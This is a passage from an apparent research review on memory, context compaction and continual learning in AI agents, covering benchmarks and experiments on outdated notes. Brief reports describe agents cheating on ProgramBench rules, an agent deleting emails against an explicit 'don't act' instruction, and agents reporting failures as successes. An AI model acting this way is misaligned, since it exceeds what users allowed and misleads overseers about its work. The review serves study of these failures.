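*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduces MemoryCode, a test of whether models follow instructions that change between sessions. In each of its 360 invented histories, which run to as many as 100 sessions, a mentor teaches a new employee simple Python conventions amid ordinary office talk and later changes some of those conventions. The model reads the whole history, then must write code that follows the current conventions. In one history, the mentor first wants variable names to end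 in "_n" and later changes this to "_z", but GPT-4o still used "_n".

The larger models followed about 90% or more of the instructions when given them in isolation. With histories of more than 15 sessions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 0.30, and near 100 sessions every model's accuracy was about 0.1. The longest history had 63,000 tokens, which fitted in every model's context window. Rakotonirina and colleagues also gave one model, Command R+, just the instructions and their updates, without the office talk. It did only slightly better, so most of its difficulty was in working out which instructions still applied.

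The tested models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better, although *LEAPS* suggests that keeping track of changes is still harder than recall. The design also makes the task easier, because all the "sessions" are in one context and the model has a complete record of the past, which a real agent would not have in a new session. Saving every transcript and reloading them all would therefore not have been enough to make these models follow the current rules.

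### What survives a summary

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code. They used a language model to list 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and to check whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints overall. They omitted only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent should do or touch. Unlike a half-built feature, which leaves traces in the code, an instruction to leave the payment module alone may exist only in the conversation.

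The experiment also included ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program that it can run, without seeing the source code. The first message forbids the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. The harness's compaction prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but many summaries still omitted these rules. The compaction counts in the table are averages over all the benchmarks in the experiment.

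| Model | Compactions per run, with a threshold of 160,000 tokens | Compactions per run, with a threshold of 380,000 tokens | Rules missing from a summary, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 2.73 |

Averaged over the models, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, so 69% of the rules survived one compaction and 36% survived ten. The constant 95% retention rate in the calculation above is therefore too high for the first compaction, which lost almost a third of the rules. Over the next nine, the loss averaged about 7% per compaction, close to the assumed 5%. The comparison is rough because the runs with many compactions came mostly from the two GPT models, which lose more rules.

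Some agents in these runs cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules in compaction can't explain why they started. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that compaction did change behaviour in an experiment modelled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. An agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails in 30 of them after compaction and a neutral request to continue. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in only 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30.

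In a broader test, Wang and colleagues placed constraints in long conversations and found that only 17% survived a single compaction on average. The best method kept 28.6% in records of coding agents, where the constraints came from real problem reports. These figures are far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open models to write the summaries, and many of their constraints were unrelated to the surrounding conversation. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

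Constraints survived compaction somewhat more often when they came late in the conversation, or when the user repeated them or introduced them as important. With one of the compaction prompts, calling a constraint important raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%. A change to the harness worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any constraints into a separate list, which the harness attached after compaction. The list captured more than 90% of the constraints. Wang and colleagues also asked models to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. The list raised the share of correct choices from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

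### Performance after text has gone

An agent can lose a lot of text from its context and still finish its task. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every compaction threshold, even though GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the threshold. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper, it scored 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with 260,000 or more.

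Salle and colleagues attribute the robustness to the tasks. The goal never changes, no user steps in, and the agent's progress is in files it can reread. The score measures whether the program works, so a forgotten rule may not affect it. This setup also limits what developers can learn from the benchmark about everyday sessions, in which users add and change instructions as they go.

No compaction method beat the ordinary summary. One variant saved the full context to a file, so the agent could in principle recover what the summary left out, but this improved no model's score. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench from 0.59 to 0.43 and left the other two models unaffected. The samples are small, with three papers and two runs of each configuration.

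*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) shows that small samples can mislead. Its harness put a helper agent's latest finding back into the context of a coding agent running on the small model Gemma 4 31B. After 48 tasks the reminder seemed to help, with 29 solved against 25 without it. After 98 tasks, the agent had solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. Running the same task twice changed the outcome about one time in five.

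Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports larger gains from removing text. In an internal test of agents that search for information over many steps, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% over an agent without context management. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model read and write files outside its context, raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents complete work that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up.

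That last result suggests that some of the gains came from agents not running out of context before they finished. The announcement gives only relative improvements, and neither test involved coding. The extra gain from the memory tool suggests that notes can preserve something useful when the harness clears the rest of the context. But Anthropic did not report whether notes from one task helped with a different task later, as durable learning would require.

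### What a larger window changes

A larger window reduces the number of compactions. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 went from about 15 compactions per run to 2. At the assumed survival rate of 95% per compaction, an instruction's chance of lasting through the run would rise from 46% to 90%. This is an improvement for work that fits within one session.

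A larger context window still only delays the problem. About 24 files the size of He's reviews would fill a million-token window, and a developer who works in the same codebase for a year will far exceed that. Even with unlimited room, the model would have to pick out the current instruction from a growing number of old ones, which the models in MemoryCode failed to do.

When the session ends, the whole context disappears, however large the window, including any instruction that survived every compaction. The separate list of constraints that Wang and colleagues tested would disappear too, unless the harness saved it to a file and loaded it into the next session.

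## Experiments comparing agents with and without memory

A few lines of code can save a list of constraints to a file and load it into the next session, but showing that the file improves that session is harder. Researchers test this by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without its saved experience.

### Why a rising score doesn't prove learning

Suppose an agent works through twenty bugs in one repository and solves four of the first ten and seven of the last ten. The agent may have learned the codebase, the last ten bugs may have been easier, or it may have been lucky. If it did all the work on one machine, files left over from earlier sessions may also have helped, such as a compiled package that lets the tests run in a later session.

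Conversely, an agent that learns a great deal may still have a flat score if the bugs get harder over time.

Lorica proposes comparing the agent with an identical one that starts every task with an empty memory, which researchers call a stateless baseline. This removes most of these problems, because an easy bug is easy in both runs and the main difference between them is the carried-over experience. An agent that scores 0.6 with its experience (the "stateful" score) and 0.4 without it has a gain of 0.2.

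An agent that already scores 0.9 without memory can't gain more than 0.1 if the maximum is 1. Normalised gain allows for this by dividing by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

In the example, the normalised gain is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.33, so the agent achieved a third of the possible improvement. An agent that went from 0.8 to 0.9 would have a gain of only 0.1 but a normalised gain of 0.5. A negative value means the agent did worse with memory than without it. Education researchers have used the same formula to compare physics courses.

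Gain is measured against the baseline, so if the agent happens to do badly in a single stateless run, its memory will look better than it is. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) therefore averages five stateless runs and uses the result as the baseline for every memory method tested with the same model on the same tasks.

### Six tasks with something hidden to learn

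Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used gain to compare 12 combinations of models and memory systems. They wrote six sequences of related problems, 301 in all. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. Problems from existing benchmarks were unsuitable because they have little in common and a strong model can solve them with what it knows from training. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each sequence.

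In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns 0.

The eighth question asks for the number of verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query and scores 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. A stateless agent may need three queries, which gives 0.80. After question 20, the database changes. For example, one table gets a new name, and a new column holds updated prices while the old column remains. An agent that keeps using its old knowledge will get some answers wrong.

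The table shows the normalised gains of the two systems with the highest averages, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures for individual tasks are calculated from the published totals.

| Task | What the agent can learn | Gain with full context | Gain with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sales forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates of different kinds of product | 71% | 65% |
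| 40 questions about a database | Names, units and layout of the tables | 25% | 44% |
| 90 scans of a radio band | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | 24% | 35% |
| 19 bug fixes in two repositories | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23% | 6% |
| 20 estimates of survival from a fictional disease | Which patient traits predict survival | 7% | −13% |
| 120 hands of poker | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 3% | 7% |

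The sales task has a large effect on the averages. Full context has an average normalised gain of 25.4%, or about 16% without the sales task. Agents in the sales task can keep their working folder from one forecast to the next, including code and fitted statistical models, so some of the gain there may come from saved files rather than from text that the model reads.

### Full context against dedicated memory systems

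The simplest system in the benchmark keeps the whole conversation in the context. Another gives the model a notepad to update at every turn, and the harness puts the notes into the next prompt. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories from the conversation and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each problem. Asawa and colleagues also tested Claude Code and Codex, each in one continuing conversation per task with automatic compaction. They ran Codex once, to save money, and every other system five times.

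| System | Model | Average normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

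Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little. It is less clear for Mem0, which had a lower average score than full context with GPT-5.4 but the same gain. The margins of error are also wide, at 3.6 percentage points for full context with Sonnet 4.6 and 5.7 for Claude Code, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

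We can also infer less from the result about learning between sessions than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent with full context works through all 40 database questions in effectively one long session. It learns in context and would lose what it learned when the session ended. Claude Code and Codex, as Asawa and colleagues ran them, have the same limitation because their lessons stayed in the conversation or its summaries. The notepad, Mem0 and ACE keep lessons in a separate store that a harness could load into a new session, but in this experiment they usually produced smaller gains than keeping the lessons in context.

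Some agents did worse with memory than without it. In a poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of poker bets) over 120 hands with a notepad, compared with 317 without memory. The opponents change without warning, so notes about one may mislead the model when it faces the next.

Agents in the transcripts also misused experience in other ways. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 and decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it changed its forecast to about 228 every year. Its next score was 0.936, so it decided it had underestimated sales and forecast growth from 321 to 580 per year. The agent was reacting to the latest result and ignoring the long-run trend it had seen in earlier years. In the disease task, an agent with a notepad gave 28 of the 36 patient groups identical estimates because the current study lacked the variables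 that defined them. It had seen some of those variables in earlier studies but did not use that evidence.

Asawa and colleagues measured an agent's gain on the first problem after a change, such as a new poker opponent, separately from its gain on later problems. On the first problem the agent has only older experience to use, while on later ones it also has recent feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad did best on first problems. Full context and Claude Code gained mostly on later ones, and ACE gained almost nothing from older experience. A system can therefore adapt quickly to its current situation but retain little that helps in the next one.

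In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly different figures. Claude Code and full context with Sonnet 4.6 tied for the highest gain, at 24.1%. Mem0's gain was 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for full context with GPT-5.4. None of the 12 systems changes its model's weights, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether training on the same experience would work better than keeping it as text.

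### Nineteen bugs in two repositories

The task closest to a coding agent's ordinary work has the agent fix nine bugs from the Python project tablib, then ten from another, tenacity. Each bug comes in a fresh copy of the repository, so files left over from one bug can't help with the next. The agent has 40 steps to submit a fix, which must then pass hidden tests. A fix on the first step scores 1, a fix on step 21 scores 0.5, and a failure scores 0. An agent can therefore raise its score by finding the right file sooner, even if it fixes no more bugs.

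| System and model | Total without carried-over experience | Total with it | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 3.0 ± 1.1 |
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 2.7 ± 0.2 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 ± 1.8 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 ± 2.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.5 | −0.8 (one run) |

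ACE had the highest total both with and without experience. Most of its lead was present without experience, so a ranking by score alone would have overstated the benefit of its playbook.

A caption in the paper describes the gain from full context with Sonnet 4.6 on this task as minimal, but the published results show a gain of 2.7 points. The results are probably right, because the overall average of 25.4% can be reproduced only with that figure. Over 19 bugs, a gain of 2.7 points is equivalent to submitting each fix almost six steps sooner. That is a useful improvement, though some of it may have come from solving more bugs.

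Neither Claude Code nor Codex showed a measurable gain, and four of the 12 systems did worse with their experience than without it. The baselines are too noisy to support a detailed ranking. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, and the standard errors don't reflect this. Five of the systems used GPT-5.4, and their totals without experience ranged from 8.1 to 10.0, a difference larger than most of the gains. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of that range, but some is probably luck.

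The repositories are also public, and both projects are several years old, so the models have probably seen much of this code in training. That would leave less for them to learn while working on the tasks. Memory may help more on a company's private codebase.

### A fresh session for every question

In November 2026, Anthropic published its own runs of the database task, which came much closer to testing learning between sessions. According to 机器之心, each question began in a new session, and the agent could carry over only a directory of memory files. After the agent answered, the harness gave it the correct answer, and the agent could write a note for later.

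The newest models gained a lot from their notes. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of the experiments, reports that Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, a normalised gain of 53% for both. If every answer was correct, Opus 5.5 went from about five queries per question to between two and three.

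The slightly older Opus 5 went from 0.564 to about 0.82, gaining more than the two newer models, which started higher and finished at about the same level. A better model can gain less because it relies less on its notes. A score of 1 is also out of reach in practice, since it would require answering every question without running any queries.

The models differed in how far they checked their own notes. Sonnet 4.6 left many scattered files with untested guesses about why an answer had been wrong. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after it saw the correct ones, and wrote corrections for its mistakes. Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it and writing a rule for future questions. Most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for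 it, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls in the data.

Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files before answering in fewer than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic added an instruction to read the files first and then test any hypotheses in them, Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled. The model's weights hadn't changed, so a weak result for an agent's memory may be partly due to its prompt.

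More detailed instructions could reduce the benefit of memory. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved clearly when the prompt merely mentioned that a memory folder was available, but both lost most of that gain when Anthropic told them to record only failures. A successful query shows which table and column to use, so an agent that doesn't record it will presumably have to find them again.

These runs meet the definition of durable learning because the notes outlasted the session that produced them and improved later sessions. But the evidence comes from one task, and the company that ran the tests also sells the models. The agent also received the correct answer after every question, which users of a coding agent rarely provide. Test results can give some of the same feedback, though passing tests don't prove that a fix is right.

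The lessons in this task are also facts and rules about one database, in terms the model already understands. Byrnes argued that notes can't replace the long process by which people acquire new concepts. These runs are consistent with his claim, but they show that notes work well for the more ordinary knowledge that a new employee picks up in the first week.

### What the models wrote down

Anthropic also had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a memory folder. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, a marker of progress in the game. Claude Fable 5 had written nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top, and earned four badges.

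Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time managing them. At around 10,000 steps it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and rules that it had worked out for itself, but not its money or position, because the screen shows both at every turn. For example, after failing seven times to catch a common Pokémon called Magikarp, it changed the timing of its button presses and caught one immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. One catch is weak evidence for such a rule, so even selective notes can contain superstitions.

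The comparison can't establish whether better notes helped Fable 5 get further than Sonnet 3.7, because Fable 5 is also a much stronger model. It would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 with no notes, or with the same notes. Neither model was run without memory, so the gain from memory can't be calculated for either. A better test would give each model the folder the other wrote. Sonnet 3.7's 413 files do show that a model can waste a lot of effort on its own notes.

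Lorica's practical lesson is to store what is hard to rediscover. In a coding project, this would include the reason for an odd design decision, but not a list of the files in a folder, which the agent can get with one command.

### Notes made from documents

An agent can also prepare notes in advance by reading a large collection of documents. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, each continuing from the one before, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files and built a wiki. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and scored the answers by how many points in a marking scheme they covered.

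With only the wiki, the agent covered 13% of the points after two sessions of wiki-building and 48% after all 128. With only a search tool, it covered 53%. With both, it covered 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone. The wiki therefore worked better alongside search than in place of it. The test had only 25 questions, so the eight-percentage-point gain over search alone is not very certain, and the tokens saved have to make up for those used in the 128 sessions of wiki-building.

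The benefit of a wiki depended on whether the answers were spread across several files. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, the agent scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, where a search usually led to one file containing the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, Claude wrote 203 kilobytes of wiki about 115 kilobytes of documents, so reading the originals would have been quicker.

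Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, which describes the repository and gives coding agents instructions for working in it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help. They ran several coding agents on established bug-fixing tasks with files that a language model had written, and on 138 new tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written their own. Each agent also attempted the tasks without a file.

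The developers' files raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while the model-written files lowered it by about 3%. Both kinds increased the cost, typically by more than 20%. As instructed, the agents ran more tests and read more files, but much of this extra work didn't help fix the bug. When the researchers removed the repositories' other documentation, the model-written files improved results, which suggests that they mostly repeated information the agents could find elsewhere.

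This experiment compares agents with and without a memory file, but it doesn't test learning from experience, because nobody wrote the files in response to an agent's failures. The line "Compile the C package before running the tests" records something an agent discovered by failing, while a general overview of a repository may contain no such lessons. The result still shows that an agent can follow a file faithfully without doing better work.

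### Tasks in the order they happened

Another group of studies uses the history of real projects. SWE-Bench-CL, which Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal released in 2025, arranges 273 problem reports from eight Python projects in chronological order. An agent works through one project at a time and can retrieve its experience with earlier problems. The benchmark measures how much earlier work helps with later problems and how much the agent forgets.

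The order is realistic, but two consecutive bugs in the same project may have nothing in common. Asawa and colleagues also criticise the benchmark for scoring only whether the agent solves a problem. If a strong agent already solves nearly all of them, a pass-or-fail score leaves little room to measure improvement. They say this is why nobody has evaluated frontier systems on it. Their own codebase task counts steps instead.

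*AgentCL* addresses the lack of connection between tasks by building sequences in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, some evidence or a way of working. It compares these with "naive" sequences, which don't guarantee any such overlap. The naive sequences were of limited use in tests on coding, research and reasoning tasks. A gain of zero may therefore mean that the agent failed to learn, or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for it to learn.

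A benchmark built around reuse may instead exaggerate how much memory helps in ordinary work. Real projects are somewhere in between. A developer who spends a month on one module gives the agent closely related tasks, while someone who fixes whatever comes in may not.

*Learning to Commit* (2026) tests whether an agent can learn a project's conventions as well as facts about it. Maintainers often reject code that works but ignores the project's style or rewrites a function the project already has. The agent first attempts old problems without seeing how the developers solved them, then compares its attempt with the developers' change and writes down the difference as a reusable skill. The test uses only changes the developers made after those the agent learned from, so the agent can't have copied the answers into its notes.

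With these skills, the agent's code fitted the project better on measures such as style and reuse of existing functions. The agent has excellent feedback because it can see exactly what an expert did for every old problem, and most established projects have years of such history. However, the experiment covered only one repository, and the agent would have less to learn from a project with less consistent developers.

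*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) instead uses simulated office work, with working documents and software that keeps its state between tasks. In its main setting, the agent must pass each level to unlock the next. The results also suggest that continual learning is a major difficulty for current harnesses.

### Retrieving a note and using it

Even when tasks repeat, an agent may save the wrong thing or fail to find what it saved. Continual-ARC, a benchmark from November 2026, separates these failures. It uses small puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Each puzzle returns later with a new grid, so the solver can reuse the rule but not the answer. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes the scoring. Each puzzle has a budget of 16, a wrong answer or an extra example uses 1, and failing to solve the puzzle uses the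 whole budget. An agent that remembers the rule should use much less of the budget when the puzzle returns.

Three open harnesses ran the puzzles on GPT-6 Luna with their memory features on. When they chose what to keep, they saved at most 1.7 points, which is close to zero. One of them, hermes-agent, loaded its saved skills on nearly all of the 175 returns, but those skills contained general puzzle-solving advice rather than the rule for the current puzzle. Another, prime-agent, never created its memory store in 600 sessions.

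On 46 of the returns, hermes-agent loaded something that named the puzzle. It solved 52% of these and used 73% of the budget on average. On the other 129 returns, it solved 81% and used 38%. The notes may not have caused the difference, because the agent may have written more of them about the harder puzzles. More worryingly, at a low effort setting, the agent ran code about 15 times per puzzle with memory switched off and fewer than three times with it on. It seems to have relied on its notes instead of working on the puzzle.

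According to Lorica, one framework saved a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose six memory entries before it saw the next puzzle. The right rule was in the context only 40 of the 154 times (26%) that a puzzle recurred and its rule was available. A coding agent has the same problem if its harness loads notes at the start of a session, before the user has described the job.

When the researchers told them to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, the same harnesses did much better, saving between 17% and 62% of the budget that memory could have saved. A program is easy to test and applies directly to the new grid, while with general advice the model has to work out the rule again. The underlying models could therefore benefit from experience, but a person had to tell them what form to keep it in.

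Developers can also train a model to use its notes better. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed set of notes raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points.

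## Experiments on wrong and outdated notes

A note helps only if it is true and applies to the current task. A false or inapplicable note can make an agent do worse than it would with an empty memory file. The table follows three invented examples from when the agent writes the note to when it acts on it.

| What goes wrong | What the agent writes | Why the note comes back | What the agent then does |
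|---|---|---|---|
| A guess becomes a fact | A test fails once and passes on the second run, so the agent writes "This test fails at random" | The note names the test, so a search for the test finds it | Ignores a failure that its own edit caused |
| A true note goes out of date | "Deploy from the branch called release" | The team now uses another branch, but the note still matches any question about deployment | Deploys old code |
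| A rule reaches the wrong kind of task | After fixing a loop that stopped one item early, the agent writes "Make loops include the last item" | The harness loads the rule for every repair | Breaks a loop that was correct |

Retrieval works as designed in all three examples, because it selects notes by relevance and has no information about whether they are true. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, gives similar examples of facts that change between sessions, such as which database a service uses and who is on call. It adds that an agent's own earlier mistakes can contradict a correct fact.

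### How a guess becomes a fact

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent that works out the rules of small video games by playing them. An early version kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. It had guessed from a bar on the screen that the number of moves was limited, but it filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as true from then on.

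Repeated rewriting makes such changes more likely. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed notes through several rounds of extraction and merging, and found that dates shifted and plans turned into past events. In a software project, "We may move to PostgreSQL" could become "The project uses PostgreSQL". On questions that depended on a correct note, replacing it with a distorted one raised the failure rates of three models by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised them by 93 to 99.5 points. But a model without the note may at least look for the answer, whereas two of the models gave false information in 96% and 100% of the cases where they retrieved an invalid note.

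A false note can also do harm after someone corrects it. Suppose an agent notes that a service uses MySQL, and later adds that its backups need a MySQL tool. If the user corrects only the first note, the second remains. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this on 462 questions. Accuracy was 0.907 when the original fact had been corrected but a conclusion drawn from it remained, and 0.996 without the old conclusion. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 0.991, so the extra text wasn't the main problem. When the error went unnoticed for longer, the agent drew more conclusions from it, and correcting the original fact helped less.

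*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies an extreme case of this process. An agent reads a few records from a store, answers a question and adds its answer to the store as a new record. If it reads a false record, it will probably write another, which makes it more likely to read false records later. Even with no attacker, 99% of the records in the store ended up false. Labelling records as trustworthy would help only if the labels were accurate, and here they weren't, because the agent's answers were only as accurate as the records it had read. The agent could not replace records, which most real systems allow. A coding agent also gets evidence from outside its notes whenever it runs the tests, so it should do much better if it uses that evidence.

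### When the facts change

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outdated notes can be worse than none. Each of its 50 runs had 160 tasks, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked for each type of task. The rule was stable at first, then changed a little, then reversed completely and finally changed back. An append-only memory, which keeps every record available, worked well while the rule was stable. During the reversal, the old records lowered the agent's success rate to 0.210, about a third below the 0.309 it achieved with no memory.

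Letting a newer record replace an older one did not help, and this version also scored 0.210. It replaced a record only after a new success, and a program that keeps choosing the old tool may never get one.

The repair that worked was to withdraw a record when evidence accumulates against it. The system groups records by the type of task they concern. For each record it counts the observations that support it, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

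q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system withdraws the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a record with ten supporting observations has q = 11/12, or 0.92, and would need 25 contradictions to fall below 0.3. The system therefore also applies a second rule, which uses only recent outcomes and can withdraw the record after the first few contradictions. The system archives withdrawn records and can restore one if the pattern it describes returns. Success during the reversal rose to 0.950. Without the withdrawal step, it fell back to 0.211.

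A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools in this test, so the 0.950 mostly measures how quickly the withdrawal rule reacts. A language model might have doubted or ignored the old records. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 0.583 with append-only memory and 0.890 with withdrawal. Keeping only the newest value also scored 0.890, because the new facts were stated outright in this test.

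A third test, on changing user preferences, again used a fixed program. Append-only memory scored 0.138 during the reversal, compared with 0.837 for no memory. A version of the repair that also tried out notes before using them removed this harm, but its score over the whole test, 0.910, was not measurably better than that of no memory.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that an outdated note enters the context, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from notes that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if

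ξη > b

If an outdated note appears in half of tasks and the agent follows it 80% of the time, the note spoils 40% of tasks. If the correct notes add 30 percentage points to the success rate, the agent would do 10 points better without any notes.

### Changes that nobody announces

An agent needs contradicting evidence to withdraw a note, and it may not get any until it has already done damage. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a friend's phone number to send them money. The number later passes to someone else. The agent finds its old note of the number, skips the lookup and sends the money to a stranger.

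The model Qwen3.8-27B made six attempts at each of 700 tasks in simulated apps. In one version of each task, the data was silently changed after the third attempt so that the old answer or action became wrong. The table shows success rates on the last three attempts.

| Agent | Nothing changed | Data changed silently |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.724 | 0.689 |
| Notes used without checking | 0.834 | 0.184 |
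| Notes checked before use | 0.807 | 0.706 |

Unchecked notes raised the success rate by 11 percentage points when they were true and lowered it by about 50 when they were false. At those rates, they are better than no notes only if fewer than about 18% of them are out of date. The threshold should be lower for agents that take actions, because a success rate counts a harmful action the same as any other failure. After the change, the agent with unchecked notes acted on the wrong target, such as by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 attempts, compared with one for the agent without memory.

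The system stores the readings that justified a note and repeats them before using the note. For the payment, it would look up the phone number again and compare it with the stored one. The check doesn't call the language model, so after the change each success cost about a quarter less than with no memory. A coding agent could do something similar with one command, for example to confirm that the build script named in a note still exists.

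The checks have limits. Ren and Zhang wrote them by hand for familiar types of task. When the model wrote its own checks for 87 unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.559 after the change, almost the same as without memory (0.552), though at a lower cost. Some checks looked at only the top few items in a ranking and missed all 18 changes that the researchers planted further down. The tasks were also repetitive, which raises both the benefit and the risk of reusing a stored answer. But rewording the requests made little difference, and the score with unchecked notes still fell from 0.917 to 0.256.

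Models may not check their notes even when they can. In a scenario from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), models with a limited budget for checking six notes often relied on an outdated one, although they could have checked the record that withdrew it. Better rules for choosing which notes to check restored correct decisions. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that success discourages checking. Agents that had used a tool successfully stopped verifying its results, and after an unannounced change they reported failures as successes. Where the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience.

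### A rule in the wrong kind of task

A true note can also do harm when an agent applies it to tasks it wasn't meant for. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, describe how stored traits such as impatience or concern about cost affect an agent's tool calls in situations where those traits don't apply. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that an agent may save a shortcut that worked on one benchmark as a general skill, without the evidence that would show its limits.

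*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in code repair. Its tasks fall into nine families, such as range-boundary errors and ordering errors. In each of 12 rounds, a model tries to repair four programs, and an editor model uses the visible failures to propose a new 360-character skill. A gate then compares the old and new skills on four other programs, using tests that neither model has seen. It also checks that the new skill does not worsen repairs on families from earlier rounds.

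The gate can't test a rule on task families that haven't come up yet. In the eight main runs, it accepted a rule about boundaries in the first round, before the agent had met any other family. Cheng and colleagues then rescored the same repaired programs under two policies, without running the model again. The average score was 0.713 with the rule applied to every task and 0.816 with it applied only to boundary tasks. An agent that never updated its skill scored 0.775, so the rule helped when limited to boundary tasks and hurt when applied to every task.

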